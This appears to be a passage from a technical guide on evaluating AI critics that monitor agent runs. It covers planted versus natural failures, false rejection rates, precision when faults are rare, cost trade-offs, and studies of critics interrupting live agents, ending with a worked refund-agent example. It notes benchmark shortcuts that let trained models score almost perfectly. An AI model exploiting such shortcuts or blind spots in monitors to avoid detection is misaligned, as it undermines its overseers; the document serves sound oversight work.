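A test of a critic should include natural failures because planted ones can leave traces that are detectable without reading the rest of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks for identifying which step of a failed run went wrong. On one, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that read each step in isolation both scored 50.3%. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Which method scores higher therefore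 depends on the proportion of planted errors in the benchmark.

The planted errors in that benchmark came mostly from different tasks than the natural ones, which may explain much of the gap. Among tasks of the same general type, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which is small enough to be due to chance. But in another of the benchmarks, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was almost always right. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in reasoning for the later steps.

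Mohammadi's step-checking critic also did much worse on natural early stops than on planted ones. Planted faults are still useful because each comes with an exact label and a matching good run, but natural runs show whether the critic catches faults at the same rate in practice.

### What the sample size buys

Mohammadi's critic rejected none of 100 clean runs. If its true false rejection rate is *f*, the chance of that result is (1 − f)^100. The usual 95% interval ends where this chance falls to 2.5%:

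(1 − f)^100 = 0.025, so f = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%

Even if a critic rejects only 3.6% of good runs, many of its rejections can be wrong, because good runs usually far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty. In 1,000 runs, a critic with Mohammadi's catch rate of 85.7% would reject 42.8 of the 50 faulty runs and, at the 3.6% rate, 34.4 of the 950 good ones. Its precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, would be 42.8 out of 77.2, or about 55%. The test result is compatible with any precision from about 55% to 100%.

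| Clean runs, none rejected | Highest plausible false rejection rate | Lowest plausible precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 21% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 92% |

The catch rate is uncertain too. If a critic catches 86% of 50 faulty runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and with 200 runs it is about five. Near-copies of one case reduce this uncertainty less than distinct cases do. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four different sentences, so they are weak evidence of how the critic would treat a promise worded differently.

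### Precision when faults are rare

The odds that a rejection is deserved follow from two ratios:

deserved : undeserved = (catch rate ÷ false rejection rate) × (faulty runs ÷ good runs)

When faults are rare, the last ratio is tiny, and only a very low false rejection rate can offset it. Kim and colleagues calculated the effect on a conference that screens its submissions, assuming that about 2% of references are fabricated. Published audits support that estimate only loosely. The table gives results for four of the twelve language models they tested without search tools.

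| Critic | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | Precision, 2% fabricated | Precision, 5% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 43 points | 16% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 75 points | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 43 points | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 21 points | 3% | 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same discrimination, but Gemini's precision is four times as high. This is because most of the work being screened is good, so a critic has far more chances to reject good work than to miss a fault. Even Gemini, the most precise of the twelve models, would raise about five false alarms for every fabricated reference it caught.

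Ghafouri's critics show the same effect. If 1% of the hospital runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest critic's rejections would be right, and if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. Another critic, gpt-oss 120B, caught the most faults (96%) but also rejected 14% of the good runs. If 5% of the runs were faulty, only about one in four of its rejections would be right.

Search tools led the citation critics to reject more references, including valid ones. When GPT-5.1 could look references up in databases, its catch rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false rejection rate rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues tested this rule separately with an ordinary program. Rejecting a reference when any of three databases lacked its title gave a catch rate of 84% and a false rejection rate of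 73%. Rejecting only when all three lacked it reduced false rejections to 5%, but also reduced the catch rate to 25%, because many altered references keep the title of a real paper.

### What skepticism costs

In the threshold model, the neutral critic catches 50% of the flawed plans and rejects 16% of the correct ones, while the skeptical critic catches 84% and rejects 50%. Both rates are 34.1 percentage points higher for the skeptical critic before rounding. In 1,000 plans, 50 of them flawed, the skeptical critic therefore catches about 17 more flawed plans and rejects about 324 more correct ones.

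Let a missed flaw cost *M* and a false rejection cost *R*. Switching to the skeptical critic saves 17*M* and costs 324*R*, so it pays only if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false rejection. In general, a stricter critic pays if

M ÷ R > (rise in false rejection rate ÷ rise in catch rate) × (correct plans ÷ flawed plans)

The same rule can show whether using the neutral critic is better than approving everything. The table gives the smallest cost ratio at which each change is worthwhile.

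| Share of plans that are flawed | Neutral critic instead of none | Skeptical critic instead of neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.25 |

When 5% of cases are flawed, a developer should use the neutral prompt if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. If a miss does only three times as much harm, neither critic is worth running. The rule assumes that a rejection prevents all the harm from a flaw, so a critic whose warnings people often ignore is worth running only if the ratio of harms is higher.

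A critic that catches more faults can also raise many more false alarms when faults are rare. In a set of 10,000 references with 200 fabricated, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 86 more fabrications and raise about 1,020 more false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if a conference would rather check about 12 genuine references than miss one more fabrication.

### What the verdict triggers

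The losses *M* and *R* depend on what happens after a verdict. For example, a false rejection may lead to a second attempt in one system and drive away a customer in another.

| Use of the verdict | Error that does the damage | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | False rejection if faults are rare; false acceptance if one fault is very costly | Complaints and stalled cases; missed faults appear only when someone checks approved runs |
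| Requesting a retry | False acceptance, which ends the loop | Approvals that come only after many attempts |
| Ranking finished candidates | A failed run that scores above a good one | The chosen run is little better than a random one |
| Sending to a person | False rejection, which uses up reviewers' time | Reviewers dismiss most of what they receive |
| Intervening in a live run | An unnecessary interruption or a bad correction | The agent succeeds less often than it does alone |

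**Blocking or sending to a person.** A critic needs high precision if its verdict can block something with no appeal, and few critics reach that when faults are rare. Kim and colleagues recommend that a conference treat a rejection as a reason for a person to check the reference, because a rejection amounts to an accusation against a named author. Sending the case to a person makes false rejections less harmful but not less frequent.

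A critic can also refer only the cases it is unsure of, but this doesn't always save work. When Claude Opus 4.7 left out the tenth of references it was least sure about, its false rejection rate on the rest fell from 15% to 10%. If a person has to read that tenth as well, the total workload may rise. It helps more to have a program settle the clear cases first. Kim and colleagues used a program that looked up references and decided 882 of 1,119, then had a language model with search tools judge the other 237. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the combination caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, only about 35% of those it rejected would be fabrications. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper bound.

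When a critic's rejection triggers a retry, a false rejection usually does little harm, but a false acceptance ends the loop. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that a verifier had accepted and found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated this share. A developer should therefore limit the number of attempts, record which attempt passed, and have a person check answers approved after many attempts.

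If a critic scores several finished runs and the system keeps the best one, a skeptical prompt that lowers every score equally doesn't change which run is kept. If the critic gives yes-or-no verdicts instead, the main risk is that it approves wrong answers, and this risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose only one of 32 answers is right. A critic that is wrong 10% of the time will approve about three of the 31 wrong answers. A random choice among the approved answers will then be right only about 27% of the time.

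*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of verifier errors by flipping a share of a perfect verifier's verdicts on a small model's answers to school mathematics problems. When the verifier was used to pick one of 32 answers, the pick was correct 77% of the time with no verdicts flipped, 53% with 10% flipped and 29% with 30% flipped. Taking the most common answer, which needs no verifier, was correct 46% of the time. A critic that is wrong 30% of the time can therefore be worse than none, and a developer should test any ranking system against a majority vote where it is possible to tell which answers match.

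Using fewer candidates is safer. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the false acceptance rate. With five candidates and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points.

### Interrupting a run in progress

A critic that reads a run as it happens can prevent damage, but it can also disturb an agent that was about to succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict at each step whether an agent would fail. Its AUC on new tasks was 94%. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

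On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the interventions triggered by the same accurate critic affected three agents very differently. At best, they left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70%. They lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 55% at best, and MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 38.5%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

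p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d ÷ (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold was 56 ÷ 68, or 82%, so the rule predicted a gain. On all 202 tasks, the best kind of intervention raised success by 2.8 points.

Within a single pilot, the rule adds nothing to a comparison of success rates. The separate rates help estimate what may happen if the agent improves. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points. But the estimate of *d* is rough, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten has few successes to disrupt.

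Better predictions would not have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded on 51% of the questions with the critic at its usual setting and on 49% when it was interrupted just as often but at random steps. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent abandoned a correct answer it was about to give. Even a critic that interrupted only runs bound to fail would have added four to eight points. Letting the agent run twice and always keeping the better run would have added seven to eleven, which favors ranking finished runs over interrupting them when the actions can be undone.

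Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, looked for the same damage with a more careful method and found almost none. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Before each irreversible action, a critic saw the run so far, and it could replace one action per run. They then restored the exact state before the replaced action, carried out the replacement, and let the agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same state and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's. This placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. Vasudev and colleagues had no such control, so some of their recoveries and disruptions may have been due to chance.

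The critics watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Critic | Failing runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs | Good runs interrupted | Effect on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
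| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

An effect of 0.8 points is one continuation in 125, so the interruptions made almost no difference to the good runs. In most of them, the critic issued its own refund or email in place of the agent's, and the agent then finished the task. However, the design made harm less likely, because Canale and Soulis kept only good runs that succeeded in at least four of five replays. Runs that stable may survive interruptions that would cause less stable runs to fail.

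The table also shows that a critic can catch a failing run without preventing the failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest discrimination, at 94 points, but Gemini 3.8 Flash prevented more failures. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted every failing run and prevented the fewest. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given a whole failed run and was told that the run had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points on the same 62 runs. During live runs, it tended to interrupt early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. A developer should therefore test a critic in the role it will have.

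A wrong correction can also make a run fail when it might have succeeded. In one late-delivery case, a critic that had read the whole run changed the agent's refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent had succeeded in three of five replays with its original refund, but it failed all five with the corrected one.

The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Vasudev and colleagues gave the agent a general warning or a forced retry, up to three times and from the first step. Canale and Soulis allowed one specific correction, just before an irreversible action. Current evidence suggests the second approach is safer, although nobody has compared the two on the same agent.

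### A worked choice for a refund agent

Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a week. A program should check each refund before a critic does, since it can confirm that the customer matches the order, that the eligibility check came before the payment, and that the amount was authorised. In Ghafouri's test, a step-checking program caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority vote of the six critics caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

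Suppose 2% of the refunds are still faulty after the program's checks, for example because the agent misread the policy. A critic reads the whole run before the refund is paid. The developer has tested two prompts for it. The neutral prompt catches 70% of these faults and rejects 4% of good refunds, while the skeptical one catches 85% and rejects 15%. A rejection holds the payment until an employee reviews it, and each review costs €2. A faulty refund that is paid loses €60 on average.

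| Per week | Neutral prompt | Skeptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty refunds held, of 40 | 28 | 34 |
| Good refunds held, of 1,960 | 78 | 294 |
| Cost of reviews | €212 | €656 |
| Losses prevented | €1,680 | €2,040 |
| Net gain | €1,468 | €1,384 |

The neutral prompt is the better choice, although the skeptical one has higher discrimination (70 points against 66). The skeptical prompt catches six more faults but requires 222 more reviews, which cost €74 per extra catch. That would be worth paying on large refunds, where a fault might cost €400, if both prompts have similar error rates there. The shop could therefore use the neutral prompt for ordinary refunds and the skeptical one above a certain amount.

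The critic should not refuse a refund on its own, because even with the neutral prompt nearly three quarters of the held refunds are good. Its verdict should include the suspect step and the rule the agent appears to have broken. If the fault is a missing step that the agent can still carry out, the agent may try once more before the case goes to a person.

The employees' decisions will show how many good refunds the critic holds, but not how many faulty ones it approves. With the neutral prompt, the critic approves about 1,900 refunds a week, 12 of them faulty. Checking 100 random approvals a week would uncover about two faulty ones every three weeks, so a fall in the catch rate could take months to notice. The shop should also rerun the paired test every month and after every change of model or prompt.
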